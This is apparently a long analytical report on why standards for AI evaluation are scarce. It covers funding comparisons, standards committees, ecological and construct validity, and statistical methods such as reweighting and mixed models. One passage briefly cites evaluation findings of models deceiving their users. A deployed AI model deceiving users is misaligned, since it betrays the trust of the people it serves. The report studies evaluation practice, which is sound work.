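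In 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals on testing AI capabilities. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, each lasting six months to two years. A $5 million grant would be almost half of CAISI's current annual budget.

The call covered three areas: harder benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, the science of evaluation, and better access for third-party evaluators. The first two are technical research under the definitions used here. The third included "evaluation and audit protocols", which are closer to standards. Applicants for benchmark grants also had to meet some conditions that a standard might contain, such as keeping a representative set of test items private and documenting the model, prompts and harness, but these conditions bound only those who took the funding.

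Total spending on technical safety research is harder to estimate because much of the work happens inside AI companies, which rarely separate it from other research. Informal estimates of total spending on AI safety range from about $400 million to $2 billion a year, so any precise ratio based on them would be misleading.

| Type of work | Who gives the money | Sum and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
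| Advocacy: elections | Donors to all AI super PACs | $79 million, 2026 election cycle | Spending on House and Senate races |
| Advocacy: elections | Industry-backed donors, through Leading the Future | $37.6 million, same cycle | Spending for or against candidates; part of the $79 million |
| Advocacy: elections | Safety-backed donors, through Public First | $23.3 million by late October 2026 | Spending for or against candidates; part of the $79 million |
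| Advocacy: mixed | Anthropic and mostly undisclosed donors, to Public First Action | Over $80 million raised by June 2026 | All funds, some of which went to super PACs |
| Policy research, with some advocacy and standards writing | Foundations, an insurer and individuals, to AVERI | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 | Start-up funding towards a two-year budget of $13 million |
| Technical research on evaluation | Coefficient Giving | $0.2–5 million per grant, 2025 | Benchmarks, evaluation science and access for evaluators |
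| Running evaluations | US government, to the AI Safety Institute | At most $10 million, 2024/25 | Authorised funding for CAISI's predecessor |
| Running evaluations | US government, to CAISI | $11 million, fiscal year 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | Mostly testing, with some guidance |
| Several types | US government, to NIST | $56 million, fiscal year 2026 | All of NIST's AI work, including CAISI |
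| Writing evaluation standards | NIST, the employers of committee members, and volunteers | No separate sum | Drafting, trial runs and committee meetings |

The sums cover different periods. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, so the $79 million covers roughly 15 months, or about $63 million a year. That is nearly six times CAISI's current budget, a little over twice what CAISI would receive if Congress granted the full request, and only slightly more than NIST's total spending on AI. Election spending also varies from year to year, and the networks will probably spend less in 2027.

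The funding gap for standards writing is almost certainly much wider than any of these ratios shows, because standards writing is only part of what NIST and AVERI do. How much wider depends on how they divide their staff's time.

### The case that advocacy is underfunded

Michael Dickens reached almost the opposite conclusion about advocacy in September 2025, in a report that the charity Rethink Priorities commissioned to find neglected work on AI. He put funding for "implementation" at less than 10% of funding for research. Implementation includes persuading politicians, drafting laws and turning technical ideas about safety into enforceable standards. Dickens argues that research reduces risk only if governments or companies act on it, and that too few people are trying to make them do so.

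The 10% figure is weak evidence. The summary attributes it to "quick estimates", and Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into technical research compared with policy and advocacy. He also says he has no background in policy.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that standards writing is underfunded compared with advocacy, because it combines the two. If research gets $100 and implementation gets $9, standards writing might get $1 of that and lobbying $8, or the reverse. Either way, standards writing gets far less than research. Many of the "enforceable standards" Dickens has in mind are also clauses in a law, which would still leave the refund evaluator without a test method.

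Dickens also cites a count by Jason Green-Lowe, who found about three AI governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe used LinkedIn profiles, so the count covers people rather than money, and a researcher may cost more or less than an advocate. It also has no category for people who write standards, who might be counted as researchers or not at all.

Green-Lowe had a personal reason to care about the balance. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws and closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. Its closure shows that a safety group could run out of money while donors were funding a good deal of research. But this is only one case, and the group's own hiring mistakes made fundraising harder.

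The Center for AI Policy had also criticised the small budget of the US AI Safety Institute. If its campaign had succeeded, the government would have funded more tests. A donor who moves money from such a group to a standards project could therefore leave the project with less government support later. This is a good reason not to treat advocacy and standards work as simply competing for the same money.

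The case that safety advocacy is neglected is weaker now than when Dickens and Green-Lowe made it, before the Public First network existed. By the following June, the network's nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, so it is hard to argue that safety advocacy in general cannot attract money. Their argument may still hold for briefing congressional staff, which was the Center for AI Policy's speciality, because a donor who gives to defeat a candidate in a primary won't necessarily pay for that.

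### How the definitions change the answer

Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as advocacy. If election spending counts, advocacy gets far more money than evaluation standards. If advocacy means only the work of nonprofits that brief officials and draft bills, the available figures don't show which gets more, because Public First Action's $80 million also covers election spending and AVERI's $7.5 million covers both advocacy and standards writing.

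Including corporate lobbying would raise the advocacy total. Dickens leaves it out because he thinks AI companies mostly lobby against safety rules. That makes sense for a donor who wants to know where safety advocates are scarce, but less so for an estimate of where all the money goes. An estimate that includes corporate lobbying should also include what companies spend on testing their own models and sending engineers to standards committees. Spending on testing in particular may be large, and counting it would narrow the gap between advocacy and evaluation without necessarily adding much to the total for standards.

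Standards writing also looks cheaper than it is because committees generally don't pay their members. Suppose a committee has 50 active members who each give it 15 days a year. NIST's proposed standards architect would earn about $650 per working day, and doubling that for overheads gives $1,300. At that rate, the members' time is worth roughly $1 million a year. Standards budgets don't include this amount because the members or their employers bear the cost.

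Eleven committees of that size would match CAISI's current budget, so unpaid work could plausibly be worth more than all the visible public money for evaluation standards. Matching election spending would take more than 60 such committees, all working on AI evaluation, and only about ten bodies write about the subject at all. Election spending would therefore still be larger after counting the value of committee time, though the total for standards could exceed the spending of a small advocacy nonprofit.

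Standards writing could be well funded even if the total is low, because drafting costs much less than winning elections. On the same assumptions about pay and overheads, a team of ten full-time drafters would cost about $2.9 million a year. The $21.3 million that the two networks spent on Bores's primary would pay for that team for about seven years.

A useful draft that stopped, or never started, for lack of funding would be better evidence. In advocacy, the Center for AI Policy is such a case, though a disputed one. In standards, NIST's zero drafts were still outlines in March and the European standards missed their deadline, but the budgets do not show whether more money would have finished either of them sooner.

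## Why standards writing attracts few funders and few people

Cost alone does not explain why standards writing attracts so little money, because drafting is cheap compared with election campaigns. Several other causes probably contribute, and some would remain even if a donor offered the money.

### Why evaluators don't pay for it themselves

A published standard is close to what economists call a public good, because people can use it without paying for it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Suppose that a standard for testing refund agents would cost $2 million to write, and that it would save each of ten evaluators $0.4 million because they could stop inventing their own methods and defending them to every client. The standard would be worth $4 million to the ten together, twice its cost. But no evaluator would pay for it alone, because doing so would mean losing $1.6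 million.

The ten could split the cost. Each would pay $0.2 million and come out $0.2 million ahead, but each would do better still by letting the others pay and saving the full $0.4 million. The split would work with up to four free riders, since six payers would each contribute about $0.33 million and gain a little. Five payers would only break even. An evaluator who doubts that five others will pay therefore has a good reason to wait.

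If an insurer covers losses from bad refunds and better tests would save it $2.4 million, it can pay the whole $2 million for the standard and still gain $0.4 million, even though the ten evaluators use it for free. Funding depends less on the total benefit than on whether one organisation gets enough of it to justify paying alone, as some insurers did in earlier industries.

AI has few obvious candidates to drive the writing of standards. Roberts and Ziosi describe industries where a few very large buyers change how their suppliers behave by demanding certification. Developers of general-purpose AI sell to customers in every sector, so no single buyer has that much influence. Most AI products also don't need to fit together the way railway carriages and track do.

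This may be changing. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes how separate companies increasingly supply the data, develop the model and adapt it to a task. A vendor that builds a refund agent on someone else's model would save money if it could rely on the developer's tests, and a shared testing method would make that easier.

Standards bodies can also charge for their work. *Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025), a campaign group's investigation of the EU's AI standards, reports that most of these bodies sell their standards and some charge steep membership fees. Charging makes free riding harder, but it is a poor way to finance a standard with few users. At $300 a copy, a standards body would have to sell about 6,700 copies to recover $2 million. Prices can deter small firms. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023),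 a workshop report on lessons from other industries, notes that private standards can cost hundreds of dollars each and that a company may need many of them.

### Committee work is hard for funders to judge

Governments and charities often pay for public goods, so free riding among evaluators doesn't explain why outside funders hold back. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (sean o h on the Effective Altruism Forum), who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme at the University of Cambridge, suggested a reason in a comment on Dickens's report. He sits on AI working groups at the OECD and the World Internet Conference. China Daily (2025) lists him as co-lead of a programme on AI safety and governance at the latter.

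Ó hÉigeartaigh calls standards work tedious and time-consuming. He writes that large companies employ people whose main job is to sit in bodies such as ISO and look after the company's priorities, while AI safety has "a few people fitting it in alongside a million other priorities". He meets the same academics and campaigners in every group, and they are all exhausted. He thinks members can make a large difference if they have time to write proposals and follow them up between meetings.

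He has also served on funding review panels, where his impression was that many people well placed to do this work struggle to get money. It helps to have produced something "flashy", such as the *AI 2027* scenario. Funders find behind-the-scenes work harder to assess, and philanthropists sometimes find it harder to get excited about.

Suppose a donor pays an expert to join a committee, and after two years she persuades it to replace "evaluators should consider repeating trials" with "evaluators shall run at least three trials per task". That change could be worth more than another benchmark, but she would have trouble proving she was responsible for it. The code of conduct at CEN and CENELEC forbids participants from revealing who else took part, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, so her colleagues could not easily vouch for her.

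The usual length of grants makes this worse. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. The longest grant in Coefficient Giving's call lasts two years, which would leave her about six months after that.

Ó hÉigeartaigh works in a field that would benefit from such grants, and he names no standards project that a funder turned down. But several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also asked for small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South, and there are few examples of such funding. Funders could make the work easier to judge by asking applicants to record which clauses they proposed and which the committee accepted. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that standards bodies credit academics for their contributions much as citations do, which would also give universities a reason to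 value the work.

### Companies can afford to send people

Roberts and Ziosi's study is useful evidence on who takes part in writing standards, because standards bodies publish little about it. The study's 50 interviews covered standards for fairness in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers chose a varied sample: people who write standards at the traditional bodies, people at rival organisations such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who would have to use the results. Committee members alone would have been a biased sample, as one interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

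The interviewees thought the traditional bodies had sound procedures and a strong reputation, and one called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. But interviewees said that civil society, smaller companies and the Global South were under-represented because taking part takes so much time and money. One said that large technology companies have well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five hours. Multinationals can also place staff on several national committees, each of which has one vote at ISO and IEC.

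Interviews can show how companies gain influence but not how often they get the result they want. Fairness is also an unusually contested subject. For example, a US rule of thumb treats a group's selection rate as possible evidence of discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to apply in the UK. A committee deciding how many trials to run would face fewer such disputes, but attending it would cost the same.

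Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count the members of JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. It found 143 people who said online, mostly on LinkedIn, that they were involved.

| Affiliation | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

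The count misses anyone who doesn't advertise the role, and Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence. But the European Commission acknowledged that industry has the majority, called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society has more experts here than on other safety rules. Commission officials do not offset industry's majority. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers and advisers on the committee but did not draft the standards.

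In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue that practical constraints rule out ideal governance of AI, and that voluntary standards from open committees are the most promising "second-best" option. On that view, critics should compare JTC 21 with the available alternatives. One of these, the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, might well include fewer outsiders than JTC 21.

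Corporate dominance of standards committees explains the shortage of independent experts better than it explains the shortage of standards, since a company that sends four people to a committee adds labour. It may also help explain why the resulting documents are so loose. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. A company can also comply more easily with a standard that resembles its existing policy, and one former participant said that companies offer their policies as starting text.

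### Consensus takes years

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi, while developers release new models every few months. τ-bench, the customer-service test, came out in 2024. A 36-month standard begun that year with τ-bench as its test method would appear in 2027. A researcher who expects a standard to be out of date by the time it is published has little reason to spend three years writing it.

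Wider participation can slow standards writing. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said some newcomers could not attend consistently, so others joined partway through and reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. A donor who paid for many short stints by independent experts could therefore delay the work. Paying fewer people to stay for the whole project would avoid some of this delay.

Committees have ways to save time. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. ISO and IEC also let an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi consider even this route slow compared with the pace of AI, and warn that its lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own text approved.

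But long delays don't always prevent useful standards. Narayanan and colleagues report that a new workplace safety rule from OSHA can take 10 to 12 years. They contrast this with LEED, a green building standard that a private nonprofit can update quickly because it works outside the regulatory process. The US government later used LEED as a baseline for its own buildings.

Many rules for testing AI would also outlast the models. "Restore the sandbox before every trial" will apply to the next refund agent as well as to this one. Roberts and Ziosi recommend dividing the work on this basis, with the traditional bodies standardising established practices, and business consortia and government AI institutes writing detailed specifications for newer problems. This would help only if the two groups worked together, and Roberts and Ziosi found that the government institutes' ties to the standards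 bodies appeared weak.

### Few people have both the skills and the access

Someone who writes a standard for AI evaluation needs to understand both measurement, including sampling and statistical error, and how frontier models behave. The evidence that such people are scarce is indirect. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent from the formal committees because they have no tradition of taking part and little incentive to learn the procedures. Most of the people who know the models best are therefore not on those committees.

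Knowing the models does not guarantee good measurement either. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper on general-purpose AI, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that evaluations often lacked robust statistical testing and that rewording the questions could change the results substantially. Evaluators may lack training in measurement, though haste would produce the same faults.

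Outsiders also need the developer's permission to test a closed model. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, describes a law school with experts in AI governance that found a clause banning any "test or review" of a generative AI product it was about to license. A developer with such control could also refuse access to people trying out a draft standard it dislikes.

Testing a draft costs money even with permission. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of running HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, on 30 models at roughly $100,000. A committee that wanted to compare scores from three laboratories running a draft method on that scale would need about $300,000.

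A committee could avoid much of the access problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It could use them to work out how many trials give a stable score, or how often an automatic grader disagrees with human experts. These models are less useful for drafting rules about access to a closed model's internals, because the difficulty there is getting the developer to agree.

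### Testing has a market, but the method does not

Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluations of large-scale risks depend on political support. They need governments to use the results, for example as a condition for releasing a model, and they need grants or public contracts to keep evaluators in business. Commercial assurance, which covers a narrower range of risks that matter to businesses, often needs neither because customers already want it.

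Charities have kept many safety evaluators going, but Leicht thinks this creates a political weakness. The same donors often fund groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can accuse those groups of lobbying for their sister organisations' income. A donor would face the same accusation if it funded a standard, the evaluators who would use it and the campaign to make it compulsory. AVERI, which does research, advocacy and standards work, could face it too.

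Leicht also thinks that publicity rewards the wrong results. A finding that a model can deceive its user gets almost as much attention if it happens in 1% of trials as in 50%, so an evaluator gains little from measuring the rate carefully. When developers release models despite alarming results, everyone gets used to ignoring evaluations. If so, few people will pay for a more precise method, because the added precision would not change anyone's decision.

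He proposes that evaluators become ordinary businesses that stay out of the policy debate, while government institutes and civil society commission their work. That would remove some conflicts of interest, but someone would still have to fund the work. If developers paid instead, the evaluators would depend on the companies they test.

The refund shop's evaluator still has no good standards to work from, even though customers pay for this kind of testing and Leicht's distinction suggests that commercial tests should get good standards first. The shop pays to find out whether its own agent works, but it has much less reason to pay for a method that its competitors can use for free. A healthy market for testing can therefore exist alongside a shortage of standards.

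### When an evaluation passes for a standard

Funders may also think that evaluations already do the job of standards. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies and governments often treat the two as equivalent, and that this gives power to the companies that design the tests.

One argument is that in other fields, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and evaluators then check products against it. In AI, the evaluation comes first and replaces the agreement. Companies can then claim the authority of standards without following the procedures that give standards that authority, such as representing different interests and responding to objections. The developer of a test for bias or child safety also starts to look like an expert on bias or child safety, which are partly moral and political questions.

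Abdu and Jacobs give the example of Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for funding for measurement. They read this as a case for delaying regulation and putting industry's technical expertise at the centre of it. Their reading is plausible but not the only one, because better measurement would also help a regulator.

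The essay analyses what companies and officials say, so it cannot show how many policymakers or donors have confused evaluations with standards. CAISI fits the argument, though, because it has "Standards" in its name but counts evaluation reports in its budget request.

Abdu and Jacobs do not think making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because the label would give evaluations even more authority. They want standards to come before evaluations and the public interest to be represented in writing both. The membership of JTC 21 shows how hard that representation is to achieve, since a formal consensus process can also have a corporate majority. The order may also be less strict in practice, because a committee can agree in advance that an AI agent handling refunds must resist fraud, but it will probably need to try several tests before it can write a precise requirement.

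### Whether it is too early for standards

Some scarcity of standards may be desirable. If evaluators don't yet know which methods work, an early standard could force everyone to use a bad method. Paskov and colleagues support standards for evaluations but warn that rigid ones could hold back progress and might even do harm.

Suppose a committee had written its standard for chatbots, with evaluators asking one question at a time and the model having no tools. An AI agent that issues refunds could then be certified without anyone testing whether it pays the wrong customer. By then, evaluators would have bought software and trained staff to follow the standard, and buyers would have copied it into contracts, so replacing it would mean spending much of that money again. In a different area of compliance, an EU assessment cited by Narayanan and colleagues estimated that a small business without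 a quality management system would spend a couple of hundred thousand euros to set one up for a single high-risk AI product. In *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) also worry about lock-in, and think AI already has too many competing standards and principles.

The objection is strong against a pass mark or a standard that names a particular benchmark, but much weaker against reporting rules. A rule could require the refund evaluator to state how many trials she ran, how she counted a pass, which harness she used and which model simulated the customer. Two evaluators could use different methods and both comply, so the rule would not stop anyone from inventing a better method.

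But reporting rules don't prevent bad tests. A vendor could choose the most flattering of the refund agent's four possible scores and honestly describe how it was calculated. The rule could prevent this by requiring both the average and the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. That would prescribe a little more but still leave the choice of tasks and tools open.

An expiry date limits the damage from a bad method by forcing a committee to renew or replace the standard. The date has to allow for how long the committee takes to write a new one. If a standard expires 18 months after publication and its replacement takes 24 months to write, work on the replacement must begin six months before the original is published. Paskov and colleagues propose a standing taskforce of independent researchers, inside the bodies that the AI Act created, to keep evaluation standards up to date.

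A standing group needs continuing funds, which makes the free-rider problem harder to solve. If upkeep raised the cost of the standard from $2 million to $2.5 million, the insurer that expected to save $2.4 million would lose money by paying for it, unless the updates also increased its savings.

Other rules need neither an expiry date nor a settled science of evaluation. Under any method, it is a mistake to leave records of one trial where the agent can read them in the next, or to use an automatic grader without checking it against human judgements. Much of this is already standard advice, as are the disclosures in OpenAI's playbook. A committee could turn that advice into requirements now, so the fact that the science is young does not fully explain the shortage.

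## Whether test results hold in real use

A clean sandbox and a checked grader make a score a fair record of what happened in the test. But the owner of the refund shop wants to know how the agent will treat her own customers. How well the score predicts this depends on the test's ecological validity, or how well the test represents real use. Psychologists have argued about this term for decades, and their argument shows why a clause that merely required "realistic" tests would fail.

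### Brunswik's cues and his sampling of situations

In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" as a narrow term for the correlation between a cue and something people cannot observe directly but use the cue to infer. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of judging a stranger's age from cues such as grey hair. The ecological validity of grey hair is its correlation with actual age. This correlation describes the world rather than an experiment, because it exists whether or not anyone is running a study.

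He also had a separate idea about experiments, called representative design. He complained that psychologists chose carefully which people to test but then generalised freely from the few tasks they set. He wanted them to sample situations as well. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how he did this himself in 1944. For four weeks an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This gave 180 judgements about objects she came across in her ordinary life.

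The choice of tasks can even produce a false finding. Psychologists had long reported that people are overconfident about general-knowledge questions, such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants. A busy airport usually indicates a bigger city, and Atlanta has one of the world's busiest, but Baltimore was larger. In a 1991 experiment, people who answered a selected set of questions were right 52.9% of the time and 66.7% confident on average. On questions about randomly drawn German cities, they were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident, so the overconfidence disappeared. A later review of 130 data sets showed much the same pattern. Sampling does not always matter this much, though. Dhami and colleagues also found nine comparisons of how people weigh evidence when making judgements, and the results were mixed.

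AI evaluators can make the same mistake. Anthropic advises building tasks from real failures, which is sensible for finding bugs, but an agent's score on such tasks will probably understate how well it performs in ordinary use.

Most psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean that an experiment resembles the "real world" and that its results apply there. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) trace how later writers confused Brunswik's term with his representative design. They complain that researchers rarely define the term and often use it to dismiss other people's experiments. The difficulty shows in a dispute from the end of the 19th century over Edward Thorndike's studies of learning, in which he shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch. A critic named Mills objected that cats could not behave naturally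 in a box, and Thorndike answered that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything wrong with them.

An auditor applying a clause that said "tests shall be realistic" would be in the same position as Mills. Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the specific setting they care about. For example, a study of where two people look while baking a cake together is evidence about that activity, and calling it "real-world interaction" adds nothing to the evidence.

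A standard therefore needs representative design. The evaluator would name the situations in which customers will use the agent, draw tasks from them and record how the test represents each one. The modern meaning of "ecological validity" is too common to change, so a committee might as well keep the term and pair it with Brunswik's method. Once several agents have both test scores and field results, the committee can also use his correlation, treating the test score as a cue and measuring how well it predicts performance in the field.

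### A realistic test can measure the wrong thing

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent resists fraud. The evaluator replays 200 randomly chosen conversations from last month in an exact copy of the shop's systems, and counts a conversation as a success if the customer does not complain within a week. The tasks and conditions are about as realistic as they could be, so the test has good ecological validity. But its construct validity is poor, because a customer who successfully defrauds the shop has no reason to complain.

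Another evaluator writes 200 short cases that each give the purchase date, the delivery date and the amount, and asks the agent whether the policy allows a refund. Two experts agree on every answer. This is a good measure of whether the agent can apply the written policy. But real customers misremember dates, send blurred photographs and change their story, so the score may not predict how well the agent handles refunds in the shop.

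*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) instead treats ecological validity as one aspect of construct validity. By that definition, the set of 200 written cases would also lack construct validity if the shop claimed that the set measured readiness for customers. The label matters little to a standards committee as long as it writes a clause for each problem. Separate clauses are needed because more realistic conversations would not correct the fraud score, and better scoring would not add the blurred photographs to the written cases.

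### Task mix and conditions

When an agent does worse in real use than in the test, either the mix of tasks is different or the agent does worse on the same kinds of task. Simple arithmetic can separate these two causes.

Suppose the shop gets two kinds of request. In a routine request, the customer has the order number and is within the 30 days. A difficult request involves a gift, a partial return or a missing order number. The evaluator mostly wrote routine tasks, while most real requests are difficult.

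| | Routine | Difficult | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test tasks (v) | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Share of field requests (w) | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Success rate in the test (q) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 82% |
| Success rate in the field (p) | 0.85 | 0.30 | 52% |

The test score is Σvq, where Σ means adding up over the kinds of request: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The field result is Σwp = 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.52. Adding and subtracting Σwq splits the gap between them:

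Σvq − Σwp = Σ(v − w)q + Σw(q − p)

The term Σ(v − w)q is the part due to task mix. Here it equals 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 of the 30 points. The term Σw(q − p) is the part due to conditions, such as impatient customers or a payment service that times out. It equals 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14, or the other 14 points.

The evaluator can correct for the mix of requests before the agent serves customers, using only the shop's records of what customers ask for. If she weights her test results by each type's share of real requests, the score falls from 82% to 66%. No one will detect the remaining 14-point drop until someone checks what the agent does in the field or makes the test conditions more like those in the field.

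Reweighting takes little work, but it makes the score less precise. If the evaluator ran 120 separate conversations, only 24 were difficult, and those 24 now determine 60% of the score. The standard error, roughly the typical size of the chance error, is about 6 points. If she had drawn 48 routine and 72 difficult requests from the start, the standard error would have been about 4 points. Reweighting also cannot help with a kind of request that the test left out, because there is no success rate to weight.

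The split also depends on which success rates are used to value the change in mix. The formula above uses the test's rates. With the field's rates, the mix accounts for 22 points and conditions for only 8. Both calculations are correct, so a standard would have to specify one. Using the test's rates is more practical because the evaluator can calculate the mix term without any field results. The split also depends on how finely she divides the requests. If gifts are harder than partial returns and the field has more gifts than the test, a table with only one "difficult" column will include the effect of that difference in the conditions term.

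### Accuracy on the test items and beyond them

The success rates in the test are estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things evaluators mean by accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar items that the benchmark's items came from.

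The refund agent's earlier results, 102 successes in 120 trials, illustrate the difference. For the 40 tasks it tried, the score of 85% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, which comes entirely from the agent's inconsistency between trials. For all the tasks the evaluator might have drawn, the margin is about 7 points, because another 40 tasks could have been easier or harder. Running each task 30 times instead of three would cut the margin for the 40 tasks to about 2 points, but the margin for all possible tasks only to about 5. The evaluator would need more tasks to narrow that further.

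Whether a buyer compares benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy can change which product they prefer. According to NIST, two models may differ significantly in the first but not in the second. A vendor could then truthfully advertise a benchmark lead that might disappear on a fresh set of similar questions.

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are treated as random draws from a population. An AI model with an ability of 2 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly about 88% of the time and a question of difficulty 2 half the time. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this approach gave similar accuracy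 estimates to plain averages but with narrower margins of error. It requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

Mixed models also give information that an average hides. On a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the AI models. The AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their answers to any one table question were more consistent from one attempt to the next. This consistency matters in practice because a shop whose agent always fails on requests involving gifts can have its staff handle them, but it can't do the same when the failures are unpredictable.

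These results predict how the agent will do in real use only if the benchmark items resemble the requests the shop receives. Generalized accuracy is accuracy on items like those in the benchmark. If an evaluator writes only routine requests, it is accuracy on routine requests in general, and even careful statistics can't make up for the missing requests involving gifts.

### How benchmarks choose their tasks

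Bean and colleagues examined how researchers choose tasks in practice. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly on machine learning and language processing, for those about language-model benchmarks. After screening, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks using the same list of questions.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that their authors had constructed, such as questions about fictional conversations. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items. About a third (32.4%) included a human baseline, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

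These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024 and covers published research, so it provides little evidence about the private tests that companies commission. A benchmark can be representative without random sampling. In over half of those reviewed, at least some items were chosen deliberately to cover a defined range of tasks. But an outsider would find it hard to tell how well those items match real use, whereas anyone can check whether an evaluator followed a random draw.

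Reusing existing questions is a common mistake. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

### When people use the system

Many AI systems only help a person do a task, so the result also depends on the person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied a case where this matters for safety. Language models had beaten experts on written tests about laboratory work, and some people were concerned that the models could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills.

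The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory over eight weeks, attempting five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

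Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A pooled analysis of all five tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial does not rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models also date from mid-2025. The trial is better evidence that scores on written tests are a poor guide to what a novice will achieve. Experts wrote many of the benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong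 answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Software development offers a similar case. Studies of coding tools had generally found that AI made programmers faster, but often on artificial tasks. The evaluator METR ran a trial with real tasks. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the participants were engineers with years of experience in the projects they worked on, and the tasks were live and unfiltered. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the trial had sixteen developers and that AI slowed them down.

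METR's follow-up in February 2026 is harder to interpret. *Vibe Coding* reports a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers, which METR called "very weak evidence" because of selection effects, where the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. For instance, if developers who rely heavily on AI refuse to join a study in which they might have to work without it, the remaining participants will not represent the profession. So a trial with real work and real workers can still have a sampling problem. The 2025 result also describes early-2025 tools and does not establish the effect of current ones.

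Whether test results hold in real use also depends on what counts as success. By May 2026, the company Faros AI had data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individuals' gains had persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster. An evaluator who measured only how quickly developers wrote code would have missed the added reviewing and bugs, even if the tasks were realistic.

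### The version that customers get

Evaluators sometimes test a system through a different interface from the one its users have. Suppose a nonprofit tests a chatbot before an election on questions about how to vote and finds that 10% of the answers are wrong or outdated. The nonprofit uses the developer interface, which lets other software send questions to the model, while voters use a website.

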